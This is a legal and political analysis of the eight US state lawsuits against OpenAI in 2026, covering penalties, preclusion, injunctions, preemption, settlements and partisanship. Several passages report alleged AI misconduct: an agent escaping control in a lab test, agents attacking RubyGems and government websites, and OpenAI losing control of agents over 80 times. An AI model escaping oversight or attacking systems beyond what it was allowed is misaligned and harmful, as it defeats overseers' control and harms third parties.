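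The Iowa Legislature's *Chapter 1068* (2026), a law written for chatbots, sets a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation and caps the total at $500,000 per operator. Thirteen violations of the Consumer Fraud Act at the maximum rate would cost OpenAI more than that cap. The new law applies only from July 2027, so it doesn't limit the present case, but OpenAI could cite it as evidence of what Iowa's legislators considered proportionate. Bird could reply that fraud deserves a heavier penalty than a breach of a new technical rule.

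### Ten thousand minors and five statements

The maximum per violation matters much less than what the court counts as a violation. Suppose that 10,000 minors in Arkansas used ChatGPT, that OpenAI made five misleading statements about its safety, and that every one of the minors, or their parents, saw all five. At $10,000 per violation, three ways of counting give very different totals:

| One violation for | Violations | Maximum penalty |
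|---|---:|---:|
| Each misleading statement | 5 | $50,000 |
| Each minor user | 10,000 | $100 million |
| Each statement seen by each minor or parent | 50,000 | $500 million |

The evidence and the harm are the same in every row, but the largest total is 10,000 times the smallest. A $50,000 penalty would be negligible for OpenAI, but a $500 million penalty in a state of about three million people would give it a serious incentive to settle.

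Arkansas's case against Janssen gives some support to counting by recipient. The trial judge counted 4,569 violations of the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, one for each copy of a misleading letter the company sent to doctors. He imposed a penalty of $2,500 for each, or about $11.4 million in total. At the same rate, one violation for each of the 10,000 minors would cost OpenAI $25 million, a quarter of the maximum.

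Most of Janssen's $1.2 billion penalty came from another claim, under a Medicaid fraud law, for which the judge counted nearly 239,000 prescriptions at $5,000 each. The Arkansas Supreme Court later held that this law did not apply to Janssen, and it sent the deceptive-practices claim back because the jury had heard inadmissible evidence. The court therefore never clearly approved counting violations by recipient, an approval Arkansas would want to cite against OpenAI.

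The jury in New Mexico's case against Meta also appears to have counted violations generously. The state's statute allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the $375 million verdict implies at least 75,000 violations. To reach that number, the jury must have counted something closer to users than to public statements.

Iowa's higher maximum is misleading because conduct does not become several violations there "merely because the conduct is repeated to more than one person", according to the text of section 714.16 in FindLaw's copy of the *Autor* opinion. In the example, the five statements would therefore cost OpenAI up to $200,000 in Iowa, however many people saw them. Without that rule, counting one violation per minor would raise the maximum to $400 million.

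Bird's lawyers can try to find more violations in other ways. If OpenAI published 200 different misleading statements, the maximum would rise to $8 million. The lawyers could also argue that each harmful conversation with ChatGPT was a separate act, not the same act repeated to more people. OpenAI would answer that the states are accusing it of one way of designing and advertising the product. The argument about conversations fits a claim that ChatGPT gave a particular user dangerous advice better than a claim that an advertisement misled the public.

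None of these maximums is a forecast, and a total far above the harm invites an appeal under constitutional limits on excessive fines.

### Whether penalties add up only in separate suits

A joint federal complaint could include all eight counts and reach the same total penalties as separate suits. If each state had 10,000 minor users and a court counted one violation per user, the maximum for the seven states other than Iowa would be $520 million under their general statutes. Penalties for the five statements in Iowa's case would add $200,000.

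Separate suits may lead to a larger final sum, because no single judge sets all the penalties. A federal judge who had to approve $520 million at once would probably ask whether the total was too much for one company's conduct. A judge in Topeka would consider only the $100 million for Kansas, and the other states' awards might not have been decided yet. OpenAI could cite earlier awards in later cases, but each state would reply that its penalty concerned only its own residents.

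Eight separate cases are more threatening in settlement talks than a single joint case, even if few reach judgment. One judge might count violations by user and award close to the maximum penalty, and OpenAI can't rule this out by persuading another judge to count by statement.

### Control of the timetable and the settlement

Each attorney general who sues alone decides when to file, which evidence to present first and whether to accept a settlement offer. The judge sets the trial date, so a state can only ask for an early one. In a joint federal action, the lead states would make most of the scheduling requests, and a small office might have little influence over the order in which the judge heard the claims.

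Separate suits under state law also reduce the states' dependence on the federal government. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on the day the eight states sued. If the commission later sued OpenAI under the federal children's privacy law, states could not bring new claims under that law, but Kansas could still sue under the Kansas Consumer Protection Act.

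The attorneys general sued less than three weeks before November 3, when voters in six of the eight states were due to elect an attorney general. None of them has said that the election affected the timing. Suing separately lets an attorney general announce a case against a famous company under their own name, a benefit that a junior partner in a large coalition gets to a lesser degree. But the four officials in Des Moines got much of their publicity by appearing together.

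A state that controls its own settlement can get much more money. Arizona, one of the October plaintiffs, sued Google alone in 2020 under its Consumer Fraud Act over the company's tracking of users' locations. Google settled for $85 million in October 2022. The next month, 40 other states settled similar claims together for $391.5 million, an average of less than $10 million each. Arizona has more people than most of those states, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

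Arizona had also spent more than two years in court and obtained internal documents, so part of the premium paid for work that other states had not done. A state that files alone and then does little would have no reason to expect the same result. The other states could negotiate with a company that had just paid Arizona $85 million.

Texas's separate deal with Meta is less encouraging. The payment to Texas of nearly $1 billion comes to roughly $30 per resident, more than Alabama received under the joint settlement but less than Maine. States in a joint action can also seek their own deals, since each remains a separate client and can usually settle or withdraw. Several of the 33 states that first sued Meta together left the case before trial. An attorney general who sues alone gains a case that can continue if the other states settle, with its own judge and evidence already in place.

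## The risks of eight cases at once

If the states had a 30 per cent chance of winning any given trial against OpenAI, a single joint trial of all their claims would carry a 70 per cent chance that all eight lost. In eight separate trials with independent results, that chance would fall to about 6 per cent. The average number of winners would be 2.4 either way, so separate suits spread the states' risk without improving any one state's odds. The results would not be fully independent, because the states rely on much of the same evidence, so the real chance of eight losses would be higher than 6 per cent. OpenAI would still have trouble winning everywhere. Bernard and Hendrix counted nine state courts, including Florida's, and Texas, California and Oregon have since added three more.

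The harm to OpenAI from losing one case depends on preclusion, the rule that a party cannot reargue a matter a court has already decided against it.

### If Kansas wins first

If a jury in Topeka found that OpenAI knew its safeguards often failed in long conversations while it was advertising ChatGPT as safe, Idaho would want to argue in its own court that this fact was already settled.

The leading case on such requests is *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979). A shareholder had sued Parklane over a misleading statement to investors. Before his case came to trial, a judge in a separate suit by the federal securities regulator found the same statement false and misleading. The shareholder asked his court to accept that finding. The Supreme Court allowed it, although he had taken no part in the regulator's case and Parklane would otherwise have had a jury decide the question. Lawyers call this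 non-mutual preclusion, because the shareholder could benefit from the regulator's win but would not have been bound if the regulator had lost.

The Court let trial judges refuse when the result would be unfair, such as when the second plaintiff could easily have joined the first case, the defendant had little reason to fight that case hard, earlier judgments contradict each other, or the second court offers the defendant useful procedures that the first one lacked. OpenAI could hardly claim that it had little reason to fight Kansas, but it would probably argue that the eight states planned their suits together and could have sued together. The states could reply that no state court was clearly able to hear all their claims, and that they all sued on the same day instead of waiting for someone else's verdict.

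But *Parklane* does not govern state courts, and Kansas law is much less helpful to Idaho. A federal statute requires each state's courts to give another state's judgment the same effect it would have in the state that issued it. In *Venters v. Sellers* (2011), the Kansas Supreme Court restated its rule that preclusion applies only between the same parties or those in privity with them, meaning people whose legal relationship is close enough to treat them as one party. Idaho was not a party to the Topeka case, so if the Idaho judge follows Kansas law, the Kansas verdict will be persuasive but not binding.

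Some judges have been less strict. In *Hart v. American Airlines* (1969), a New York trial court let the families of plane-crash victims rely on an earlier Texas verdict against the airline. The court applied New York's looser rule and rejected the argument that Texas law should control. An Idaho judge could do the same, but OpenAI would have a good argument on appeal.

The states would therefore do better if Iowa won first. The Iowa Supreme Court accepted non-mutual preclusion in *Hunter v. City of Des Moines* (1981), with limits much like those in *Parklane*. A Kansas judge would probably have to give an Iowa judgment the effect it has in Iowa, so Kansas could benefit from an Iowa win, while Iowa could not count on the reverse. Parents suing OpenAI in California could also try to use the Iowa finding. OpenAI might object that a judge had decided the Iowa case without a jury, but *Parklane*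 allowed preclusion in that situation, at least under the federal Constitution.

Preclusion would settle facts more readily than it would settle whether OpenAI broke the law. A finding about what OpenAI knew means the same thing in Idaho as in Iowa, but a ruling that its advertising was "deceptive" under Iowa's statute does not decide whether it was deceptive under Idaho's. The first court would also have to state clearly what it had found. If a jury found only that OpenAI had deceived consumers, nobody could tell which of its many statements the jury thought false.

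Suppose the states have the same 30 per cent chance in each trial, but a win in the first would also decide the other seven cases in their favour. After a loss, each of the seven would go to trial on its own. The average number of winning states would then rise from 2.4 to about 3.9. That overstates the benefit, because a binding finding of fact is less than a complete victory, but it shows why the two sides could fight hard over which case goes first.

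### If Kansas loses first

If Kansas lost, it could not sue OpenAI again over the same conduct, even if Arizona's lawyers later found a memo that would have won the case. Preclusion normally covers claims a party could have brought as well as those it did, so Kansas could not try a new legal theory about the same advertising. It could still sue over what OpenAI did afterwards. The first state to go to trial therefore takes a risk that the others largely avoid, and they can learn from its mistakes.

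A loss in Topeka would not end Nebraska's case, because Nebraska was not a party there. OpenAI might argue that the shared counsel and identical passages put the eight states in privity, so that a judgment against one binds the others. *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008) suggests that this argument would fail. An aircraft enthusiast sued for government records about a vintage plane and lost. His friend then sued for the same records with the same lawyer. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to bind the friend to the first judgment merely because the two men wanted the same thing and had cooperated, though it left open whether he was acting as the first man's agent.

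A state that controls the first case could be bound by a loss there, even if it isn't a party. In *Montana v. United States* (1979), a contractor on a federal dam challenged a Montana tax in state court. The federal government told the contractor to sue, approved the complaint, paid the lawyers and directed the appeal. After the contractor lost, the Supreme Court held that the government could not bring the same challenge itself. If Nebraska's office directed the trial in Topeka and the case was lost, OpenAI could cite *Montana* to argue that Nebraska was bound by the result. Exchanging drafts and witnesses involves far less control, but the states have a reason to record who makes the decisions in each case.

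A first win would still help OpenAI in practice. Judges elsewhere would read the Kansas decision, and the other states' settlement demands would look less credible. Under *Parklane*, the win could also keep other states from relying on a later loss. The Court's example was a railroad that injures 50 passengers in one collision, wins the first 25 suits and loses the 26th. It would be unfair to let the remaining passengers rely on that one defeat. If Kansas lost and Iowa then won on the same facts, a Montana judge who accepted the Court's reasoning would probably make Montana prove its case from the beginning.

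### What Florida asked its court to order

OpenAI has to obey every court's orders about its future conduct, so differences between those orders are harder on the company than different rulings about its past conduct, which judges can tolerate.

Florida's motion of September 28, 2026 is the clearest example so far. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, Florida wants the Highlands County court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, to keep minors in the state off ChatGPT, and to stop the chatbot from using first-person language and from prolonging conversations. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state wants the order to cover Altman too. A person who disobeys an injunction can be held in contempt of court and fined or even jailed.

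Florida's motion calls this "a rare request" because OpenAI has publicly endorsed it: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." That endorsement is limited evidence, though, because a company can sincerely want rules that slow every laboratory and still oppose an order that slows only its own. The endorsement may be more useful for answering a claim that such limits are technically impossible.

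Most of the requests would apply only within the state. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) describes the motion as an attempt to restrict how OpenAI operates ChatGPT in Florida. That is accurate for the ban on minors, because OpenAI could offer Floridians a different version of the app. *Florida asks court to bar OpenAI from developing new models* (Reuters, 2026) leads with the bar on new models, which would apply wherever OpenAI works.

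Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) mentions similar requests from some of the eight states to restrict self-improving models until OpenAI shows that the models are aligned with human values. If a Florida judge required one independent review and an Arkansas judge required a stricter one, OpenAI could comply with both orders by meeting the stricter standard. But the most cautious judge would then set the rule for the whole country, including for states that had asked for something milder. Opsahl quotes McCuskey's assurance that the suits are not meant to impede AI, but this assurance would not bind an Arkansas judge.

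Orders that truly contradict each other are more likely over data. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the attorneys general want data deleted, while six of the eight have told OpenAI to preserve evidence. A judge in Phoenix could order OpenAI to erase children's conversations that a judge in Topeka wanted it to keep for trial. OpenAI faced a similar problem in 2025, when a federal magistrate judge in the New York copyright litigation ordered it to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, and the company protested that this broke its privacy commitments to users. Judges can usually resolve such conflicts by having the company lock the data away until the cases end, but someone has to tell each judge about the other's order.

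### Whether one state's judge can limit work in California

A court with power over a company can order it to act, or not to act, in another state, according to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, an influential summary of the case law. It is harder to say whether a Florida judge may use that power to control research in San Francisco.

OpenAI's best precedent is *BMW v. Gore* (1996). An Alabama doctor, Ira Gore, bought a new BMW for about $40,750 and later learned that the company had repainted it. BMW did not tell buyers about repairs that cost less than 3 per cent of a car's price, a policy that was legal in many states. An Alabama jury awarded Gore $4,000 for the car's lost value and $4 million in punitive damages. It apparently reached the punitive figure by multiplying his loss by the roughly 1,000 repainted cars sold across the country, only 14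 of them in Alabama. The state's highest court halved the punitive award, but the US Supreme Court held that even $2 million was grossly excessive. It said that a state may not punish a company to change its lawful conduct in other states.

*Gore* was about money, but its reasoning applies at least as well to an injunction, which changes conduct directly. If OpenAI's development work is lawful in California, a Florida order against that work looks like the nationwide policy that Alabama was not allowed to impose. The same reasoning limits penalties, since Kansas can't penalize OpenAI for misleading people in Ohio.

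California's own lawsuit complicates OpenAI's defence that the testing was lawful where it took place. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes a case about models that went rogue without proper safeguards, which is much of what Florida complains about. If California wins, OpenAI can no longer use that defence. But a California judge would then be the obvious choice to decide the remedy, and Florida's order would look less necessary.

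The states have a good reply in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa and elsewhere faced pressure to rebuild their barns. The producers argued that the Constitution forbids a state law whose practical effect is to control business outside the state. The Supreme Court rejected that rule because many state laws influence what companies do elsewhere, and California was regulating only sales within the state.

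Florida could rewrite its request along those lines. An order could bar OpenAI from offering Floridians any model that had not passed an independent review, instead of barring it from developing the model. OpenAI could then still develop the model and sell it in Georgia. It has kept a product out of some markets before. When it launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, it left out Britain and the European Union. If OpenAI preferred to have every model reviewed rather than lose its Florida customers, that would be its own choice, as it was for the pork producers.

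This is the states' best reply, but it barely addresses the danger that worries them most. One of the two models in the Hugging Face incident had not been released, and a ban on selling unreviewed models in Florida would not have stopped a laboratory test in which an agent escaped.

For that danger, the states could cite *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907). Fumes from two Tennessee smelters were killing forests and crops in Georgia, and the Supreme Court held that Georgia was entitled to an injunction. An AI agent that breaks into computers in another state resembles the fumes more than the repainted BMW, because the harm crosses the border. Florida's motion lists several such attacks, including one on RubyGems, a service that distributes software code, and attempts to hack US government websites. California's later complaint adds that OpenAI told the California Attorney General's Office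 that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

Even so, the comparison only partly supports Florida's case. Georgia took its case to the US Supreme Court, which could treat both states fairly, and not to a Georgia judge. Florida would also need evidence that the testing endangers computers in Florida. Given such evidence, a judge could reasonably order OpenAI to isolate its tests and monitor them closely. An order to stop developing new models would go well beyond the harm and would be much more likely to be overturned on appeal.

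### Federal law and executive orders

Under a rule called preemption, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. OpenAI can raise preemption as a defence in each of the eight courts, but so far little federal law supports that defence.

Congress has considered blocking state AI laws but has not done so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill.

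In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome. It also called for a bill that would override many state AI laws but leave child-safety laws alone. The order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, because a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to displace state law.

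That policy would also be awkward to apply to the suits against OpenAI. They rely mainly on general statutes against deception, most of them decades old, that aren't specific to AI. Nebraska's design code and Arkansas's privacy law are newer, but they protect young people. The federal government would have more reason to object to the requested limits on developing models, because those affect its interest in keeping American AI companies ahead. It could file a brief supporting OpenAI on that point without opposing the claims about children.

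Existing federal statutes offer narrower defences. The federal children's privacy law blocks state liability that is "inconsistent" with it. In *Jones v. Google* (2023), a case about the tracking of children on YouTube, the federal appeals court for the western states held that states may forbid the same conduct as the federal law. Arkansas goes further by covering teenagers, while the federal law covers only children under 13. OpenAI could argue that Congress chose that age deliberately. Arkansas could answer that Congress regulated data about younger children and left teenagers to the states, which seems the more natural reading.

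OpenAI may also cite Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. That defence fits these suits badly because OpenAI wrote its own advertising and ChatGPT generates its own answers, even if it was trained on other people's text.

The greater risk for the states is a future federal law. In 2005 Congress protected gun makers from many lawsuits over crimes committed with their products and required courts to dismiss those already pending. New York City lost its suit against the industry under that law. A similar law for AI companies could end all eight cases at once. A state that had already settled would be in a better position than one still preparing for trial.

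### Documents and witnesses

OpenAI is answering many of the same questions from many parties. Besides the states that have sued, the 42-state coalition has subpoenaed the company, private plaintiffs are seeking evidence in California, and the Federal Trade Commission has reportedly made demands more than 50 pages long about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Each court can set its own deadlines and decide which documents are relevant. Lawyers in all eight states may want to question Altman under oath.

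The two sides can reduce the repetition. OpenAI could give every state the same set of documents, and lawyers from all eight could question a witness in one session and use the transcript in each case. The states would still have to agree on who asks the questions and how to divide the time, which would bring back some of the bargaining they avoided by suing separately.

OpenAI has a stronger reason than cost to worry about eight sets of rulings. If seven judges refuse to make it hand over an internal safety report and the eighth orders it to, all eight states may end up with the report. A company usually tries to prevent this with a protective order, a court order limiting who may see confidential documents and what they may do with them. The states will want each order to allow sharing with other attorneys general. Courts often favour such sharing because it saves work. In *Foltz v. State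 Farm* (2003), the federal appeals court for the West said it strongly favours giving people in related cases access to such documents. State judges don't have to agree, and some may require the other states to accept their court's authority over any leak.

California's experience suggests why the states need one good ruling. Its complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI may have had legitimate security or legal reasons for leaving things out. A judge in any of the states could examine those reasons and order a fuller answer if the incidents were relevant to that state's claims.

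A company that reveals a document containing legal advice, even by mistake, can lose the right to keep it secret. A federal judge can order that a disclosure in the case will not have that effect in any other court, state or federal, but a state judge has no such power over the courts of other states. OpenAI would therefore need agreements or orders in each of the eight cases, and if it revealed a document by mistake in one, the states suing in the others could argue that it had lost that right. OpenAI would not have had this disadvantage in a joint federal case.

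The states have to give evidence too. OpenAI can ask what their schools and health departments knew about ChatGPT, and whether state employees use it. In the federal litigation against Meta, a magistrate judge ruled in 2024 that attorneys general had to produce records from their states' agencies, although many of them argued that they did not control those agencies. Eight state judges may decide that question differently. Sharing experts is also risky. If a psychologist testifying for Montana makes a damaging concession under cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers can use the transcript when she testifies for Idaho.

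### The pull towards one settlement

OpenAI has little reason to settle with Idaho alone on terms that require a special version of ChatGPT for the state's two million people. It would pay more for a deal that ended most of the state cases, set one standard for the product and removed the risk of a court finding that other plaintiffs could use. A settlement usually contains no admission, and because no court has decided the disputed facts, other plaintiffs normally cannot use it to stop OpenAI from contesting those facts in their own cases.

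Attorneys general often carry out such a deal through nearly identical consent judgments, one in each state's court, which removes the danger of conflicting orders. The deal can also give the states more than a trial would, because the Supreme Court held in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986) that a consent judgment may include broader terms than the court could have ordered. For example, OpenAI could agree to outside reviews of every new model even if *Gore* would have stopped a Florida judge from ordering them.

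As more states sign a settlement, the remaining ones become more valuable. A holdout may be able to ask for a premium because it can keep the threat of a damaging verdict alive. Washington State refused to join the national opioid settlement with three drug distributors, went to trial, and settled in 2022 for $518 million. The reward for risking a loss at trial was not large. The state attorney general's office said the settlement was about $46 million, or roughly a tenth, more than Washington's share of the national deal.

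Companies protect themselves by making the amount they pay depend on how many plaintiffs settle. The opioid distributors promised their full payment only if enough states and local governments gave up their claims, so each government that signed had a financial reason to persuade the others. If OpenAI did the same, a state that wanted to continue alone would face pressure from the other states as well as from the company.

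A state that settles early risks seeing a more stubborn state get better terms. It can ask for a "most favoured nation" clause, which promises it the best terms the company gives any comparable state. Florida had such a clause when it settled with the tobacco companies in 1997 for $11.3 billion. Minnesota held out until the end of a trial the next year and got better terms, so the companies had to raise Florida's total to about $13 billion.

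Such a clause makes the first settlements easier to reach but the last ones harder. Suppose OpenAI had paid seven of the eight states $10 per resident and Nebraska, with about two million people, demanded $15. Without the clause, the extra $5 would cost OpenAI $10 million. If the other seven all had the clause, OpenAI would have to pay the extra $5 for each of the roughly 24 million residents of all eight states, or about $120 million. It would then have good reason to go to trial against Nebraska over a sum it could otherwise easily afford. Negotiators often try to avoid this by exempting settlements made after a trial has begun, but that gives a determined holdout a reason to get to trial.

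## How bipartisan the group is

Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans: Tim Griffin of Arkansas, Raúl Labrador of Idaho, Brenna Bird of Iowa, Kris Kobach of Kansas, Austin Knudsen of Montana, Mike Hilgers of Nebraska and JB McCuskey of West Virginia. Kris Mayes of Arizona is the only Democrat. Xinhua called the suits a "coordinated bipartisan legal effort", but *Platformer* wrote in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* that the Republican majority gave the issue "a notable partisan cast". Any broad settlement with OpenAI will need attorneys general from both parties.

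### Membership, balance and aims

The October group is bipartisan in the loosest sense of having at least one member from each party, but only because it includes Mayes.

"Bipartisan" can also mean that a group's party balance is close to the national one. In *2026 State Attorney General Elections* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale counted 29 Democratic and 22 Republican attorneys general, including the District of Columbia's, after Democrats gained five offices in November. There were therefore 24 Democrats and 27 Republicans when the states sued, and a group of eight in that proportion would have had about four of each. Eight names drawn at random would include no more than one Democrat about once in 27 draws. The imbalance is too large to put down to chance, which is unsurprising because attorneys general choose their partners.

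The suits look much more bipartisan if the term means that people in both parties want the same thing. Mayes makes the same core accusation as the Republicans and asks for the same kinds of remedy. The clearest difference in aims is between two Republicans. Griffin wants a ban on self-improving models until OpenAI proves them safe, while Hilgers talks about winning the AI race. Two more Democrats, Rob Bonta of California and Dan Rayfield of Oregon, sued OpenAI in November over some of the same conduct.

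No attorney general of either party is known to have sided with OpenAI. By contrast, when Democratic attorneys general investigated Exxon Mobil over climate change in 2016, 11 Republican attorneys general filed a brief supporting the company. *Platformer*'s phrase therefore describes the October group's membership better than the issue.

### Earlier coalitions against OpenAI and Meta

Most of the Republicans had already acted together against OpenAI. On May 12, 2026, Knudsen and nine other attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, asking it to scrutinize OpenAI's filings when the company went public. All ten were Republicans, according to MTPR (2026).

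They were concerned about money rather than children. They accused Sam Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest" (West Virginia Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*). They argued that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of the shares because the funds hold pooled investments that would include OpenAI (Bloomberg Government, *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering*, 2026).

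Bird led the next letter, which 15 attorneys general sent to Altman on August 3 after the Hugging Face incident. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency* (State AG Report) identifies all 15 as Republicans. In *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), Bird called AI "a powerful tool for good, when harnessed safely" and accused OpenAI of playing down the breach.

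In the August letter, sent before the October suits, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states told Altman that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and that they intended "to take decisive action". They also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful activities.

The table compares these letters with the other large coalitions on technology. For the suits against Meta, each official's party is as of October 2023.

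| Coalition | Members | Republicans | Democrats | October plaintiffs that took part |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| All suits against Meta filed on October 24, 2023 | 42 | 20 | 22 | Arizona, Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia |
| The joint federal complaint among them | 33 | 14 | 19 | The same five |
| Letter to the SEC, May 2026 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia |
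| Subpoena to OpenAI, June 2026 | 42 | At least 13 | At least 10 | Not public |
| Letter to OpenAI, August 2026 | 15 | 15 | 0 | Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska |
| Settlement with Meta, August 2026 | 51 | 25 | 23 | All eight |
| Suits against OpenAI, October 14, 2026 | 8 | 7 | 1 | All eight |

The other three members of the Meta settlement are US territories. The figures for the subpoena are minimums, because OpenAI would not tell Bloomberg (2026) which states were involved. But a coalition of 42 has to draw heavily on both parties, with at least 13 Republicans and 10 Democrats even if all five US territories belong to it and count for neither party.

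By party, the October group resembles the groups that signed the two letters far more than it resembles the coalitions that sued Meta or settled with it. Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and Nebraska signed both letters. Kansas signed only the August letter, West Virginia signed only the SEC letter, and Mayes signed neither.

### Republican networks and the November elections

Republican and Democratic attorneys general have separate organizations, which raise money for candidates and bring officeholders together. The Republican Attorneys General Association dates from 1999 and the Democratic one from 2002. After the November elections, Republican attorneys general met in Dallas and Democratic ones in Chicago, according to NPR's *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (2026). An attorney general looking for partners in a lawsuit is likely to start with the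 people at those meetings.

The two letters fit this explanation. Of the 17 Republicans who signed at least one, nine had sued OpenAI by early December: the seven October plaintiffs, plus James Uthmeier of Florida and Ken Paxton of Texas. The other ten Republicans signed neither letter, and none of them is known to have sued. But officials who criticize a company in a letter are the most likely to sue it, so the pattern could reflect a shared concern about OpenAI as much as party ties.

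Elections distinguish the Republicans who sued from those who only signed letters. Six of the eight October plaintiffs were on the ballot on November 3:

| State | Attorney general in October | Result on November 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Kris Mayes (Democrat) | Won, 55.5 to 44.4 per cent |
| Arkansas | Tim Griffin (Republican) | Won without an opponent |
| Idaho | Raúl Labrador (Republican) | Won, 59.8 to 40.2 per cent |
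| Iowa | Brenna Bird (Republican) | Lost to Nate Willems, 49.1 to 50.9 per cent |
| Kansas | Kris Kobach (Republican) | Lost to Chris Mann, 49.4 to 50.6 per cent |
| Montana | Austin Knudsen (Republican) | Not on the ballot |
| Nebraska | Mike Hilgers (Republican) | Won, 55.7 to 44.3 per cent |
| West Virginia | JB McCuskey (Republican) | Not on the ballot |

The Associated Press called Arizona's race for Mayes by the next day (Schutsky, 2026, *Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes wins reelection, Associated Press calls race*), and Labrador won another four-year term in Idaho (Ratliff, 2026, *Idaho AG Race*). The Kansas result took until Friday because it was close enough to require an audit. Mann, who beat Kobach after losing to him by a similar margin in 2022, will be the first Democrat in the office since 2011 (Johnson County Post, 2026, *Conservative crusader Kris Kobach loses Kansas attorney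 general seat*).

Seven Republican attorneys general sought another term in November. Six of them had sued OpenAI by election day: the five in the October group and Uthmeier, who won narrowly in Florida. The seventh, Drew Wrigley of North Dakota, had signed neither letter. Eleven other Republicans had signed a letter but were not seeking another term. Only three of them, Knudsen, McCuskey and Paxton, had sued, and Paxton was running for the US Senate.

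This pattern makes it more plausible that Republicans facing election wanted a case that would be popular with voters. But the numbers are small, and the pattern could have other causes. Four of the 11, including Paxton, were about to leave office, so they had less reason to start a case that could take years. Griffin had no opponent to worry about. Bird was in a very close race, yet two weeks after suing OpenAI she was campaigning mainly on her prosecutions and her ties to President Trump, according to *Bird and Willems offer competing visions for Iowa Attorney General's Office* (Barton, 2026). Knudsen's and McCuskey's terms run until January 2029, so neither had an obvious motive tied to the 2026 election.

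WilmerHale attributed the Democratic gains largely to straight-ticket voting, in which people choose one party for every office, so the defeats of Bird and Kobach don't show that the suits were unpopular.

### The New York-led investigation and the shared lawyers

Few of the October plaintiffs are Democrats, perhaps because Democratic attorneys general were waiting for the 42-state investigation. Harvey reported that New York's Letitia James, a Democrat, leads it. Its members could reasonably want to see OpenAI's documents before suing. Of the 12 Democratic state attorneys general seeking re-election in November, only Mayes had sued OpenAI by election day.

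Waiting explains why so few Democrats sued better than it explains why so many Republicans did. The investigation has at least 13 Republican members, or at least 18 if it includes no territories, so most or all of those Republicans were waiting too. Membership also may not hold states back for long, since some of the states that have sued are probably members.

The group's makeup may also be explained by the lawyers the eight states share. If a private firm offered a prepared case mainly to offices it already knew, the group would reflect the firm's contacts. This could explain why Mayes joined as well as the Republicans, while the party network explains only the Republicans.

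### Why Mayes joined

Filips reported that Mayes presented her suit as a defence of Arizona's consumers and minors. She also asked for federal action in her office's *Attorney General Mayes Urges Congress to Protect Americans from Unchecked AI Development*.

These reasons for suing OpenAI don't explain why Mayes sued alongside seven Republicans. Her career suggests she would find that easier than most Democrats would. She served on Arizona's utility commission as a Republican and became a Democrat in 2019. She won her first term as attorney general in 2022 by 280 votes after a recount, and Trump carried Arizona two years later. A child-safety case with Republican partners posed little political risk for her. She had also worked with Republicans on a very similar subject in the joint complaint against Meta.

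### What party makeup changes

Research on attorneys general gives some reason to be surprised that the October group, which brought consumer-protection suits against a company, has seven Republicans and only one Democrat. *Federalism on Trial* (2015), by the political scientist Paul Nolette, describes how attorneys general came to make national policy by suing companies together and negotiating settlements that changed how whole industries behaved. In his work on partisanship, Nolette found that the parties divided most sharply in suits against the federal government, while coalitions against companies more often included both parties.

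In *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization* (2018), the law professors Margaret Lemos and Ernest Young distinguish "vertical" conflicts, in which states sue to protect their freedom to set their own policies, from "horizontal" ones, in which groups of states compete to control national policy. They expect horizontal conflicts to make polarization worse. The paper is mainly about litigation over national policy, so the distinction fits a consumer case only loosely. Still, Nebraska's request for penalties over harm to Nebraskans leaves other states free to choose differently, while the ban on self-improving models that Arkansas requests would set policy for the whole country. If the suits become a partisan fight, it is more likely to be over requests like Arkansas's than over children's safety.

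This research does not measure whether bipartisan coalitions win more often in court. The makeup of the October group should matter less than usual in court, because each court hears only one state's case. The judge in Boise would consider the same statute and evidence even if all the other plaintiffs were Democrats.

The Google search case suggests that a coalition that starts with one party can win. In October 2020, the Justice Department and 11 state attorneys general, all Republicans, sued Google over its dominance of internet search. California, Michigan and Wisconsin, which had Democratic attorneys general, joined within a few months. In 2024 a judge ruled that Google had broken antitrust law. But the Justice Department did much of the work, so the case is weaker evidence of how states would do alone.

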